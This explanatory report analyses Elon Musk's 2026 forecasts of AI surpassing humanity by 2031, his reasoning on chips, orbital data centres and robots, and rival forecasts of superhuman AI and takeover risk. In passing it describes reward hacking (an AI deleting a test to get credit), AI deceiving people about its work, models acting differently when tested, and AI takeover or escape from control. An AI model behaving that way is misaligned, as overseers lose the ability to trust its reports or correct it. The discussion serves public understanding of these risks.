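# Elon Musk's forecast that AI will surpass all human intelligence by 2031

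## What Musk predicted in 2026

On 18 May 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted in an interview with Forbes that within about five years artificial intelligence (AI) would exceed the sum of all human intelligence and there would be at least 100 million humanoid robots. He also predicted that the world economy would double. He made versions of these claims several times in 2026, before and after the interview, and they do not always agree.

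Musk gave the interview on the day he lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had sued over its conversion from a nonprofit into a business and wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. A jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony and rejected the claims after deliberating for two hours, Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). According to Semafor, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Forbes' *Musk Vows Appeal After Losing $150 Billion OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a newsletter item from the next day, places the interview with Randall Lane, the magazine's chief content officer, at a Forbes dinner in Palo Alto. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

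Musk's prediction of a world full of AI and robots is also a prediction of demand for his own companies' products. He helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later, as Fortune (2026) recounted. He now runs a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion shortly before the interview. Tesla writes self-driving software and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In January Musk said that some Optimus robots were already doing simple tasks in a Tesla factory, and that he expected to sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027.

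### What the claims mean

In AI research, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Musk's timeline has two milestones: AI smarter than any one person, and AI smarter than all people together. Other forecasters mostly use different ones. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary widely. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. An AI smarter than any one person would meet most definitions of AGI, but whether it counted as superintelligence would depend on how much smarter it was.

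The "sum of human intelligence" is Musk's own phrase, and he gives no way to measure it. It could be a higher threshold than superintelligence, because a single system might outclass every living physicist and novelist and still do less thinking in a year than eight billion people do. Musk's wording also varies. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he said that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", which suggests comparing AI with humanity working together. A "sum" suggests adding up individual minds, which could give a different result.

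Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), a report of his July interview with The Economist, gives another version of the prediction, in which "AI compute" will exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI, and anyone with chip sales figures can count it. In the opening exchange of the interview, however, Musk spoke of AI and did not mention compute. The difference matters because a forecast about hardware is much easier to make and fulfil than a forecast about what the hardware will be able to do.

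The other two claims are easier to define. The robot figure counts the humanoids that exist at a given moment, so it should not be compared directly with the number manufacturers sell in a year. The size of the world economy is usually given as *gross world product*, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Musk treats all three claims as parts of one process, in which better AI makes robots useful and robots then multiply output. But he could be right about AI and wrong about robots, for example if AI passes every human test by 2031 while factories are still struggling to build robot hands.

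### The statements in order

Musk's exact words are available for some of these occasions, but only paraphrases for others. The World Economic Forum transcribed his remarks at Davos. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), from the site CEOInterviews.AI, is a partial transcript of his remarks to The Economist. The Forbes robot figures come from a secondary report, EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026), which appeared on 26 October, five months after the interview. Fortune quoted a podcast that Musk recorded in January, and the financial site Longport summarised his appearance at a technology conference in March.

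The record of the G20 meeting on 1 September is the weakest. *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the American forum Free Republic, copies a summary of a video of the speech, which places Musk at a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A Chinese report, *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%，未来十年人形机器人将达10亿台* (网易科技, 2026), says he spoke by video link to finance ministers and central bankers in Asheville, in the same state. EconoTimes also reports that it was the innovation meeting. The disagreement hardly affects the forecast, since the forum post and the Chinese report give the same figures for robots and the economy. The source for the Chinese state television interview later that month is *马斯克预测未来世界* (2026), a short item from the Chinese business news site 每经网.

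| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What Musk forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | *Moonshots* podcast | AI surpasses the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 | Fortune |
| January | Davos | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031; more robots than people, no date given | World Economic Forum |
| 11 March | Abundance Summit | World economy could grow tenfold in ten years | Longport |
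| 18 May | Forbes interview | At least 100 million humanoids in five years, perhaps 1 billion | EconoTimes |
| June | Post on X | "4 or 5 years" | Musk's own post |
| 23 July | The Economist interview | AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| 1 September | G20 meeting | More than 1 billion humanoids within ten years; world economy up by 20% to 30%; AI far better than people at software tasks in 12 to 18 months | SmokingJoe |
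| 23 September | Chinese state television | At least 1 billion humanoids in ten years, perhaps 10 billion in 15 and 100 billion in 20 | 每经网 |

### What stayed fixed and what moved

Musk's predicted date for AI overtaking humanity as a whole hardly moved. At Davos he gave 2030 or 2031 and added "call it five years from now". His June post implies mid-2030 to mid-2031, and his July interview implies about mid-2031. Any drift is only a few months, well within the margin of such rough estimates. He hedged throughout, saying "probably" at Davos and telling The Economist in July, "Roughly five years is my guess." Because he repeated the guess for half a year, 2031 is a fair date to hold him to, although the repetition adds no evidence for it.

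His nearer milestone is harder to follow. In January Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. In September he said AI would reach what he called "Stockfish level" at digital and software tasks in another 12 to 18 months, which is September 2027 to March 2028 if counted from the G20 speech. Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. The two forecasts can be reconciled, because beating people as thoroughly as Stockfish does is a higher standard than being smarter than they are. But the September forecast covers only work done on a computer, where AI is already strongest, and its window ends after the latest date he gave in January for AI to be smarter than any human.

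Musk's robot forecast changed most visibly. In May he thought a billion humanoid robots were possible within five years, by 2031. By September he was forecasting a billion within ten years, by 2036. EconoTimes noted the different timelines, but the forecasts do not strictly contradict each other. A billion was the top of a range in May and a minimum in September, so someone could believe that it is possible by 2031 and certain by 2036.

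The minimum from May and the figures from September form a regular series: 100 million robots in 2031, 1 billion in 2036, 10 billion in 2041 and 100 billion in 2046. That is tenfold growth every five years, or about 58% a year for 15 years. The last figure is about a dozen robots for every person now alive. Musk seems to have extended the cautious end of his May forecast and stopped mentioning the bold end, so 100 million by 2031 is the robot claim to test. The later figures deserve less weight, both because they are further off and because Musk said at Davos, just before he gave his dates for AI, that he did not know what would happen in ten years.

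### Whether the economy doubles by 2031

It is less clear whether Musk gave the doubling of the world economy the same five-year deadline. The best evidence that he did is a Spanish headline from 31 May, less than two weeks after the Forbes interview. Negocios TV's *Elon Musk dice lo que pasará en 2030* (2026) puts the words "double and 1,000 million humanoids" in quotation marks and dates them to 2030. The headline does not say what will double, and its date is a year earlier than five years from May 2026. It also presents the billion robots as a definite prediction, while EconoTimes reported them as a possibility. A doubling of the economy by about 2031 is a reasonable reading, but the headline is weak evidence for a precise date.

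Musk's other remarks about growth do not settle the question, because they imply very different growth rates. An economy that doubles in five years grows by about 15% a year. The tenfold growth in ten years that Longport reported from the March conference would require about 26% a year, doubling the economy roughly every three years. At the G20 meeting, he spoke of AI enlarging the world economy by 20% to 30%. The reports do not make clear whether he meant a single increase, which would fall far short of a doubling, or yearly growth, which would double the economy in under four years.

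By September, a different forecast of doubling was also circulating. *馬斯克：20年後可能有1,000億台人形機器人* (鍾, 2026), a Taiwanese report of the state television interview, links to an article whose headline says Musk expects US growth to double to 4% in 2027. That forecast is about the growth rate of one country's economy, not its size. An economy growing at 4% a year takes nearly 18 years to double in size, so confusing the two would make a fairly ordinary forecast seem extraordinary.

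Without a deadline, the prediction means almost nothing, because any economy that keeps growing eventually doubles. Doubling by 2031 would require far faster growth than the world economy has recorded over any comparable period.

### A remark from 2014

Another remark became linked to the forecast in late May. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns AI Advancing Far Faster Than Most Realize* (2026) reported that Musk had written on X on 29 May that few people understood how quickly machine intelligence was advancing. But the post reproduced in the article came from an account called ElonomyX, which was quoting him.

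The words are much older. Emerj, a site that catalogued Musk's early statements on AI, lists nearly the same sentence under 6 October 2014, when the writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him on stage at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* quotes Musk as saying at the same event that progress was "much faster than almost anyone realises, even within Silicon Valley", and the 2026 post repeats that phrase with only the spelling changed. Fortune (2014) also reported the remark that week, in slightly different words. The only notable difference is that Shortlist and Fortune have "artificial intelligence" where Emerj and the 2026 post have "machine intelligence".

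Musk may well have said something similar in 2026. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) credits him with the view that the world is moving towards superintelligent AI faster than most people realise, but this is a paraphrase, and the Forum's transcript of the conversation contains no such sentence. The version that spread in May almost certainly dates from 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

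## Why Musk expects it, and what he concludes

Musk made his case over several long interviews, and most of it appears in two of them. The Singju Post (2026) transcribed his January conversation on the *Moonshots* podcast with Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, and the investor Dave Blundin. In February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, questioned him for nearly three hours in *Elon Musk*. Diamandis and Blundin mostly agreed with Musk, while Patel and Collison pressed him harder on the engineering. Their objections are a useful test of his reasoning.

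Some steps in the argument are things Musk has observed. Others continue a trend into the future, and a few he simply assumes.

| Step | Kind of claim | Basis Musk gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip output is growing faster than electricity supply outside China | Observation | Experience of building data centres; industry figures |
| AI keeps improving about tenfold a year | Extrapolation | Better software, better chips, bigger budgets |
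| Orbit becomes the cheapest place for data centres by about 2029 | Assumption | A cheap, rapidly reusable rocket, still in development when he spoke |
| AI outclasses people at nearly all computer work by the end of 2027 | Extrapolation | What happened in chess |
| Robots improve on three fronts at once, and the gains multiply | Extrapolation | Progress in software, chips and mechanical dexterity |
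| Robots build more robots | Assumption | None; he says it does not happen yet |

### Chips, power and a tenfold gain each year

Musk has dealt with the power shortage himself. When xAI built Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, high-voltage lines ran right past the building, but connecting to them would have taken a year. The company wired together gas turbines instead, and after trouble with permits in Tennessee it put the power plant across the border in Mississippi. He estimates that a gigawatt of generating capacity can power about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, after allowing for networking, cooling on the hottest day of the year and turbines that are out of service.

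He has described the wider gap in different ways. In February he told Patel that electricity output outside China was nearly flat and that chips would start piling up unused towards the end of 2026. In September he told the G20 meeting that AI chip production was rising by 40% to 50% a year and available power outside China by 10% to 20%, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). He now expected a shortfall of at least 15 gigawatts in 2027, which is a smaller and slightly later gap than the one he described in February.

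More chips alone would not produce the progress he expects. At 40% to 50% a year, annual chip output grows five- to eightfold in five years. But Musk said on *Moonshots* that AI was improving about tenfold a year and would keep doing so for the foreseeable future, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over the same period. He did not say what he was measuring. Faster chips would supply some of the difference and better software most of the rest. He thinks a model of a given file size could be about a hundred times more intelligent than today's, running on the same computer, but that would account for only two years of tenfold growth.

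Musk also argues that the basic method of intelligence must be simple, because the DNA that encodes a human brain is short. This is a reasonable argument for optimism about AI in general, but it is less useful for predicting dates. A simple method can still be hard to find, and even a brain encoded by short DNA needs decades of experience before it can do physics.

Musk does not use his growth rates to calculate when AI will pass humanity in any of these interviews. In February he told Patel "maybe in five or six years", which would be 2031 or 2032, slightly later than the dates he gave in January. The forecast is best read as a judgement that the growth is too fast for the date to be much later.

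### Moving the data centres into orbit

Musk proposes to solve the power shortage by putting the computers in space. A solar panel in orbit produces about five times as much power as one on the ground, he says, because there is no night, weather or atmosphere to reduce the sunlight. It also needs no batteries and little glass or framing, which in his view makes space solar ten times cheaper overall. He told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, probably closer to 30. He expected that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI capacity every year than the total operating on Earth, or at least a few hundred gigawatts a year.

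Musk assumes that satellites will carry 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, so launching a million tons a year would provide 100 gigawatts. At roughly 100 tons a flight, this would take 10,000 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or slightly more than one an hour. A few hundred gigawatts would take two or three times as many. Musk thought that 20 or 30 ships could manage 10,000 flights, with each ship flying again after about 30 hours. Thirty ships at that pace would make almost 8,800 flights a year, so his estimate is roughly right if the ships almost never break down.

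*Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025, a company record. To reach 10,000 a year in five years, it would have to more than double its launches every year, using a new rocket, Starship. In January Musk said that SpaceX had reflown Starship's booster but not yet the whole vehicle, and that full and rapid reuse was at the limit of human intelligence.

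The cost of a flight is just as uncertain. Musk told the *Moonshots* hosts that a flight might eventually have a marginal cost of about $1 million and carry 10 megawatts of computing. That is 10 cents a watt, or about $10 a kilogram. In the same conversation, he recalled an older target of well below $100 a kilogram, which would allow up to $1 a watt. He put the price of Chinese solar cells at 25 to 30 cents a watt, so launching the equipment could cost less than the cells or several times as much.

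Patel objected that energy is only 10% to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre. Most of the rest is chips, which are hard to repair in orbit. Even if orbital power were free, a rise of 11% to 18% in all the other costs would cancel the saving. Musk replied that the problem was getting electricity at all. This is a good reply if companies cannot buy power on the ground, because an expensive chip earns nothing while it is switched off. But the case for orbit then depends on continued failure to build power stations on Earth.

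That failure may not last. Patel pointed out that solar panels on about 1% of the land in the United States could supply a terawatt, twice the country's average electricity use. Musk's main objections were permits and import tariffs, which a government could change. On *Moonshots*, Musk himself had suggested that batteries charged at night and discharged by day could double the electricity the country delivers, without any new power stations. On his figures, that would add half a terawatt, more than several years of the power growth that now worries him.

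Musk had a sensible answer on repairs. Faulty chips tend to fail early, so SpaceX could run them on the ground first and launch only those that still work. But when Patel asked about radiation and replacing cables with laser links, he went back to the shortage of gas turbines. Ma cites a Deutsche Bank note that describes the challenges as more about engineering than physics. This gives the idea some independent support, but it is not a cost estimate and does not make 2029 any more likely. Other companies are interested too. The startup Starcloud had an AI server in orbit by late 2025, and Google could launch a prototype in 2027.

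Chips may be a harder limit than rockets. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts in February, so Musk's forecast requires adding roughly ten times that amount in new chips every year. Musk agreed that chips would become the bottleneck once power was plentiful. He also said that he did not yet know how to build a chip factory, and that a new one takes five years to reach high-volume production. A factory begun on the day of the interview would therefore reach that stage at the end of his five-year forecast.

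The orbital forecast for 2031 looks very unlikely on Musk's own numbers, but his AI forecast could still hold without it. On his schedule, space would become the cheapest location for data centres only two or three years before 2031, so most of the progress up to then would have to come from those on Earth.

### The chess engine and the spreadsheet

Musk expects AI to surpass people at computer work well before robots surpass them at physical work. In February he said he would be surprised if, by the end of 2026, AI could not do everything a person with a computer can do. In September he set a higher standard and a later date, forecasting "Stockfish level" by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*. He had said on *Moonshots* that he likes the comparison with Stockfish, a chess program, because people who play it lose without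 even knowing why.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for AI. The rules never change and every game has a clear result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each game without a human judge. Programming is partly like this, because code can be tested, but a business plan or a legal strategy is much harder to score. Musk's comparison is therefore strongest for software and mathematics and weaker for the rest of office work, where AI may still improve quickly but has no such clear results to learn from.

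Tests can also mislead. Patel raised *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier," since a badly designed rocket engine will fail whatever the AI claims about it. Patel replied that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Physical tests are also harder to run, because blowing up an engine takes far more time and money than losing a game of chess.

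Musk compares companies to spreadsheets to argue that better AI will change the economy. "Computer" was once a job title, and whole buildings of people did calculations that one laptop now does. A spreadsheet in which people calculated a few cells by hand would be slower and less accurate than a fully automatic one. Musk argues that companies made up entirely of AI and robots will likewise beat companies that keep people involved in the work. He told the *Moonshots* hosts that AI could already do at least half of white-collar jobs, but that inertia was holding it back until competition forced companies to change. The analogy works only if AI becomes better than people at every part of a company's work, including persuading customers and taking legal responsibility, as Musk assumes it will.

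### Robots that build robots

Musk says a robot's usefulness is the product of three things that are each growing exponentially: its AI software, its chips and its mechanical dexterity. On *Moonshots* he called this a "triple exponential", but the product of three exponentials is an ordinary exponential whose continuous growth rate is the sum of the three. If each doubled every year, usefulness would rise eightfold a year. He therefore expects Optimus to be a better surgeon than the best humans in three years, or four with some margin.

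But when factors are multiplied, one weak factor limits the result. A robot with excellent software is of little use in a factory if it cannot pick up a screw. Musk told Patel that the hand was harder than all the other electromechanical parts combined, and he gave no figures for how fast dexterity was improving. He also accepted that training the robots would be harder than training Tesla's cars, which collect data from millions of drivers. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 30,000 robots practise tasks in what he called an "Optimus Academy", alongside millions of simulated ones.

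Musk expects the most dramatic growth to come from robots making robots, which he calls the "infinite money glitch". Collison asked about land and copper, which more robot labor cannot create. Musk conceded that growth would not be infinite, but he still expected an economy many orders of magnitude larger, drawing on energy collected in space. Patel saw the plan as circular because building the first million robots takes the kind of manufacturing that the robots are supposed to provide.

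Musk replied that the loop could close quickly, but his other answers suggest otherwise. He guessed that the current generation of Optimus could do perhaps 10% to 20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, and said that Tesla would go on hiring people. If robots do a fifth of the work, the same number of people can produce only 25% more, so growth will depend on hiring until robots can do nearly all the jobs. He also expected production to begin slowly because Optimus has no existing supply chain.

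Robots matter more to Musk's economic forecast than his headlines about AI suggest. His G20 forecast of a 20% to 30% gain from AI was probably for a single rise in output, not yearly growth, because he put the gain at "on the order of US$20 to US$30 trillion per year" (Bernama, *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct*, 2026).

He repeated the estimate to Walter Isaacson in a podcast broadcast on 20 October. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of excerpts, he attributes the 20% to 30% gain to digital AI alone and compares it to whales and dolphins, which have large brains but no hands to change the world with. Robots would supply the hands, and The Standard reports that he expected them to multiply the gain by as much as ten, with each robot doing the work of at least five people. By his figures, AI software alone would not come close to doubling the economy, so a delay in the robots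 would also delay the doubling.

### Who would be in control

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk in July whether people would still be in control in ten years. He thought it unlikely. He said AI would surpass people in intelligence by far more than people surpass chimpanzees, and that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge. He had told Patel much the same in February, saying that if there were a million times more intelligence in silicon than in biology, it would be "foolish to assume" that anyone could keep control of it.

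Chimpanzees, however, did not design us. They could not choose what humans would want, inspect human brains, or test a few thousand humans before deciding whether to have more. AI developers can do all of these things with their systems, at least in part. Blundin made a similar point on *Moonshots*, saying that AI was not a force of nature and "can be directed toward any outcome that we want".

That is too confident, because designers sometimes fail, as reward hacking shows. Patel worried that people would no longer be able to catch reward hacking once AI produced designs they could not understand. Musk's remedy is to build better tools for looking inside an AI, so that engineers can trace a mistake or a deception back to its origin. He praised the AI company Anthropic's work on this and considered the problem solvable. But the tools would have to improve as fast as the AI they inspect, which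 he expects to improve tenfold each year.

A second weakness in the comparison is that greater intelligence does not by itself decide who serves whom. Diamandis mentioned a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that developers might give AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet she spends much of her time doing what it needs. The chimpanzee comparison does show that a species cannot count on outwitting a much cleverer one, so people would have to get the AI's motives right before they lost the ability to control it.

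Musk's own plan depends on this. He wants AI to value truth, curiosity and beauty. He often cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was, and decided to deliver them dead. He concludes that developers should never force an AI to lie. He also thinks that a curious AI would keep people around because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that Soviet physicists were truthful about physics while working for a dictatorship, and that an AI might find a use for the Earth that interested it more than people do. Musk answered that he was offering probabilities and that trying was better than not trying.

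If the plan works, people might live rather like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Musk pointed out to Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to protect some of them. In October, according to Huxiu's translation, he told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably not care enough about people to rule them. The comparison with chimpanzees is less comforting than he makes it sound, since they are endangered, mostly because people wanted their land for other things.

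### Abundance, and who would provide it

Musk nevertheless told The Economist that the most likely outcome is "an age of amazing abundance" by 2036, in which people can have anything they can think of, unless something like a world war prevents it. When asked in the same interview how his companies would make money, he said "Money won't matter in 2036", according to the transcription site Cockatoo.

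Musk argues that prices depend on the ratio of money to goods. If machines increase the supply of goods faster than governments create money, prices fall, and governments can safely send everyone cheques, which he calls "universal high income". He admitted on *Moonshots* that he had not worked out the details, and he predicted social unrest along with the prosperity. In *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist found it odd that he is willing to pay "trillions in tax" but also argues that money will be irrelevant within a decade.

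A larger problem is that Musk predicts abundance and the loss of human control for the same decade. Cheap production could allow machines to give everyone what they want, but it does not explain why they would if nobody can tell them to. Musk's answer is that AI will have good values, so the abundance depends on the success of his plan to make AI value curiosity and truth. If some people did remain in control of the machines, he would also need a reason to expect those people to share the output.

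### The 10 to 20% figure

Musk has often been linked with an estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. In July, Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had given that number before and asked whether he had changed his mind. He replied that there was still a risk and said, "It's not zero". When she asked whether he still put it at 10% to 20%, he began talking about the heat death of the universe. According to the summary at the top of *Elon Musk on AI*, he "maintained" the figure, but in the transcript below it he neither repeated nor withdrew it.

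He told Isaacson in October that the threat to human survival remained, but the translated excerpts again include no number. The 10% to 20% figure is therefore an older estimate that he has not renewed. His tone has changed, and he now prefers to "look on the bright side", which The Economist observed also suits his businesses.

Even the old figure would be compatible with his optimism, since an 80% to 90% chance of survival means humanity would probably survive. But the most likely outcome is a poor guide when the alternative is extinction. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. Few passengers would accept that risk just because the flight would probably be safe.

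### Whether anyone could stop it

Musk says he used to call for a slowdown in AI but came to think this was pointless. He told the *Moonshots* hosts that he could be a spectator or a participant, but he could not stop AI. His own history seems to have persuaded him, as each attempt to make AI safer had ended up speeding it up. He helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and by July he considered Anthropic the leader in AI. He also said in July that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the likely result of AI was abundance.

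This is good evidence that founding another AI company is a bad way to slow AI down, but much weaker evidence that governments could not slow it. Musk himself describes several bottlenecks in the industry where governments could intervene, including one where they already have. He told Patel that three companies cast the critical blades for gas turbines, that about five make the main machines in chip factories, and that export restrictions on one of those five, the Dutch firm ASML, kept China from producing advanced chips in vast numbers. Agreement between the United States and China would be difficult, and Musk may be right that it will not happen, but the obstacle would be political rather than technical.

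### Rivals as reviewers

Musk proposes that AI companies check one another. In July he said that the leading laboratories should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and should give competitors a week or two to examine new models before release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. Fortune reported that he wanted government to act only if a company had flagged a security problem that it was not working to fix.

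He was building on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for the American government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk would include Chinese laboratories and have reviewers report dangers to both Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist. In October he told Isaacson, as an example, that if a rival found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the model's developer would have to delay the release and fix it. He argued that legislation takes years while AI changes from week to week. The same preference for light regulation appears in Financial News' *Musk and Zuckerberg Appear at G20 Meeting, Urge AI Deregulation* (2026), a Korean report that describes Musk and other business leaders urging ministers to deregulate at the September meeting.

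The proposal has advantages, since rival laboratories have the expertise to find dangerous flaws and a commercial reason to look for them. But the same motive could lead them to exaggerate a competitor's problems, or to review each other leniently so that everyone's models are released on time. A week is also short for testing a system that may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A review before release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, where a system powerful enough to escape control might first do so.

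It is also unclear whether OpenAI would take part. In July Musk said that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might need to "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world". By October, according to Huxiu's translation, he doubted that OpenAI could be included because he no longer trusted what Altman told him. Without OpenAI, one of the leading laboratories would go unreviewed.

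## Forecasters who expect superhuman AI by about 2031

Many others also expect AI to overtake people by 2031, and some researchers now think it could happen in 2027. Musk extends a trend of tenfold yearly improvement, while most of these forecasters expect progress to speed up as AI takes over the work of AI research.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. An AI company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This helps its researchers find better training methods sooner and train a more capable model, even without more chips. The new model can do a larger share of the research, so the next improvement takes less time. Eventually the pace might depend almost entirely on the AI and its computers.

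Suppose a milestone is 36 months away at the pace people could manage without AI. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and never gets better at research, the wait falls to 21 months. If that progress also makes AI better at research, the multiplier grows. With a multiplier of 1.7 for the first third of the work, 2.5 for the second and 4 for the last, the three stages take about seven, five and three months, or 15 in total. The later multipliers are invented, but a more distant milestone generally leaves time for more rounds of improvement to compound.

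Research also needs experiments, which limit how much AI can speed it up. To find out whether a training method works, a company usually has to train a model with it, which takes chips and time however clever the researchers are. Suppose that half of the 36 months is spent waiting for experiments. An AI that did everything else ten times as fast would cut the other 18 months to about two, but the total would still be almost 20 months, and no further speedup of that work could bring it below 18.

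Better ideas might replace some of the experiments. A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments because they drop bad ideas early and test on small models first. If AI could halve the number of experiments, the total time in the example would fall from 20 months to 11. The size of this effect is the main uncertainty in the argument, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and good judgement may not be enough to predict which.

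### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has done the most to turn this argument into dated forecasts. It became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Developers slow down in one ending and race on in the other.

The year in the title was the authors' most likely single year, though many readers took it as their expected date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and puts other members' medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. It describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The most likely year can come well before the median because AI could arrive decades later than that year but only a year or two earlier.

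The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. In late 2025 it expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to 75%. By April Kokotajlo had moved his own median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

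In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a simple method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, subtract one (since a factor of one means no help), and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. Kokotajlo put the factor at 2, thought the excess over one was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder when the factor reached 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. Some of the evidence for fast doubling came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who the group thought probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

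The group's latest forecast is for a much earlier arrival. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

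### The report that moved the forecast

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

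Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They had not expected so large an effect by November, which had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model.

As they point out, speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the earlier example, where experiments take up half the time, researchers would have to do their own part of the work almost six times as fast. If METR is right, either AI is already helping enormously or experiments hold research back less than the example assumes.

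But the estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3, and the 36-month wait would fall to 28 months instead of 21. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

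The AI Futures Project supports its new dates with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. One keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and two others extend Anthropic's figures on automation and staff productivity. METR's report is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated earlier than the group thought in August, but moving the likely date to 2027 relies heavily on one company's recent, partly secret results.

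### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard technique for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called this his most important sentence. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the American military.

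Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

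The figures for one year are consistent with each other. A takeover should be less likely than superintelligence because it also requires that people cannot control the AI and that its goals conflict with theirs. But the figures are personal judgements, and Christiano did not present them as the output of a model.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Hinton gave no date or probability, so his remarks support the direction of the other forecasts but not a deadline of 2027 or 2031.

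### What the heads of the AI companies have said

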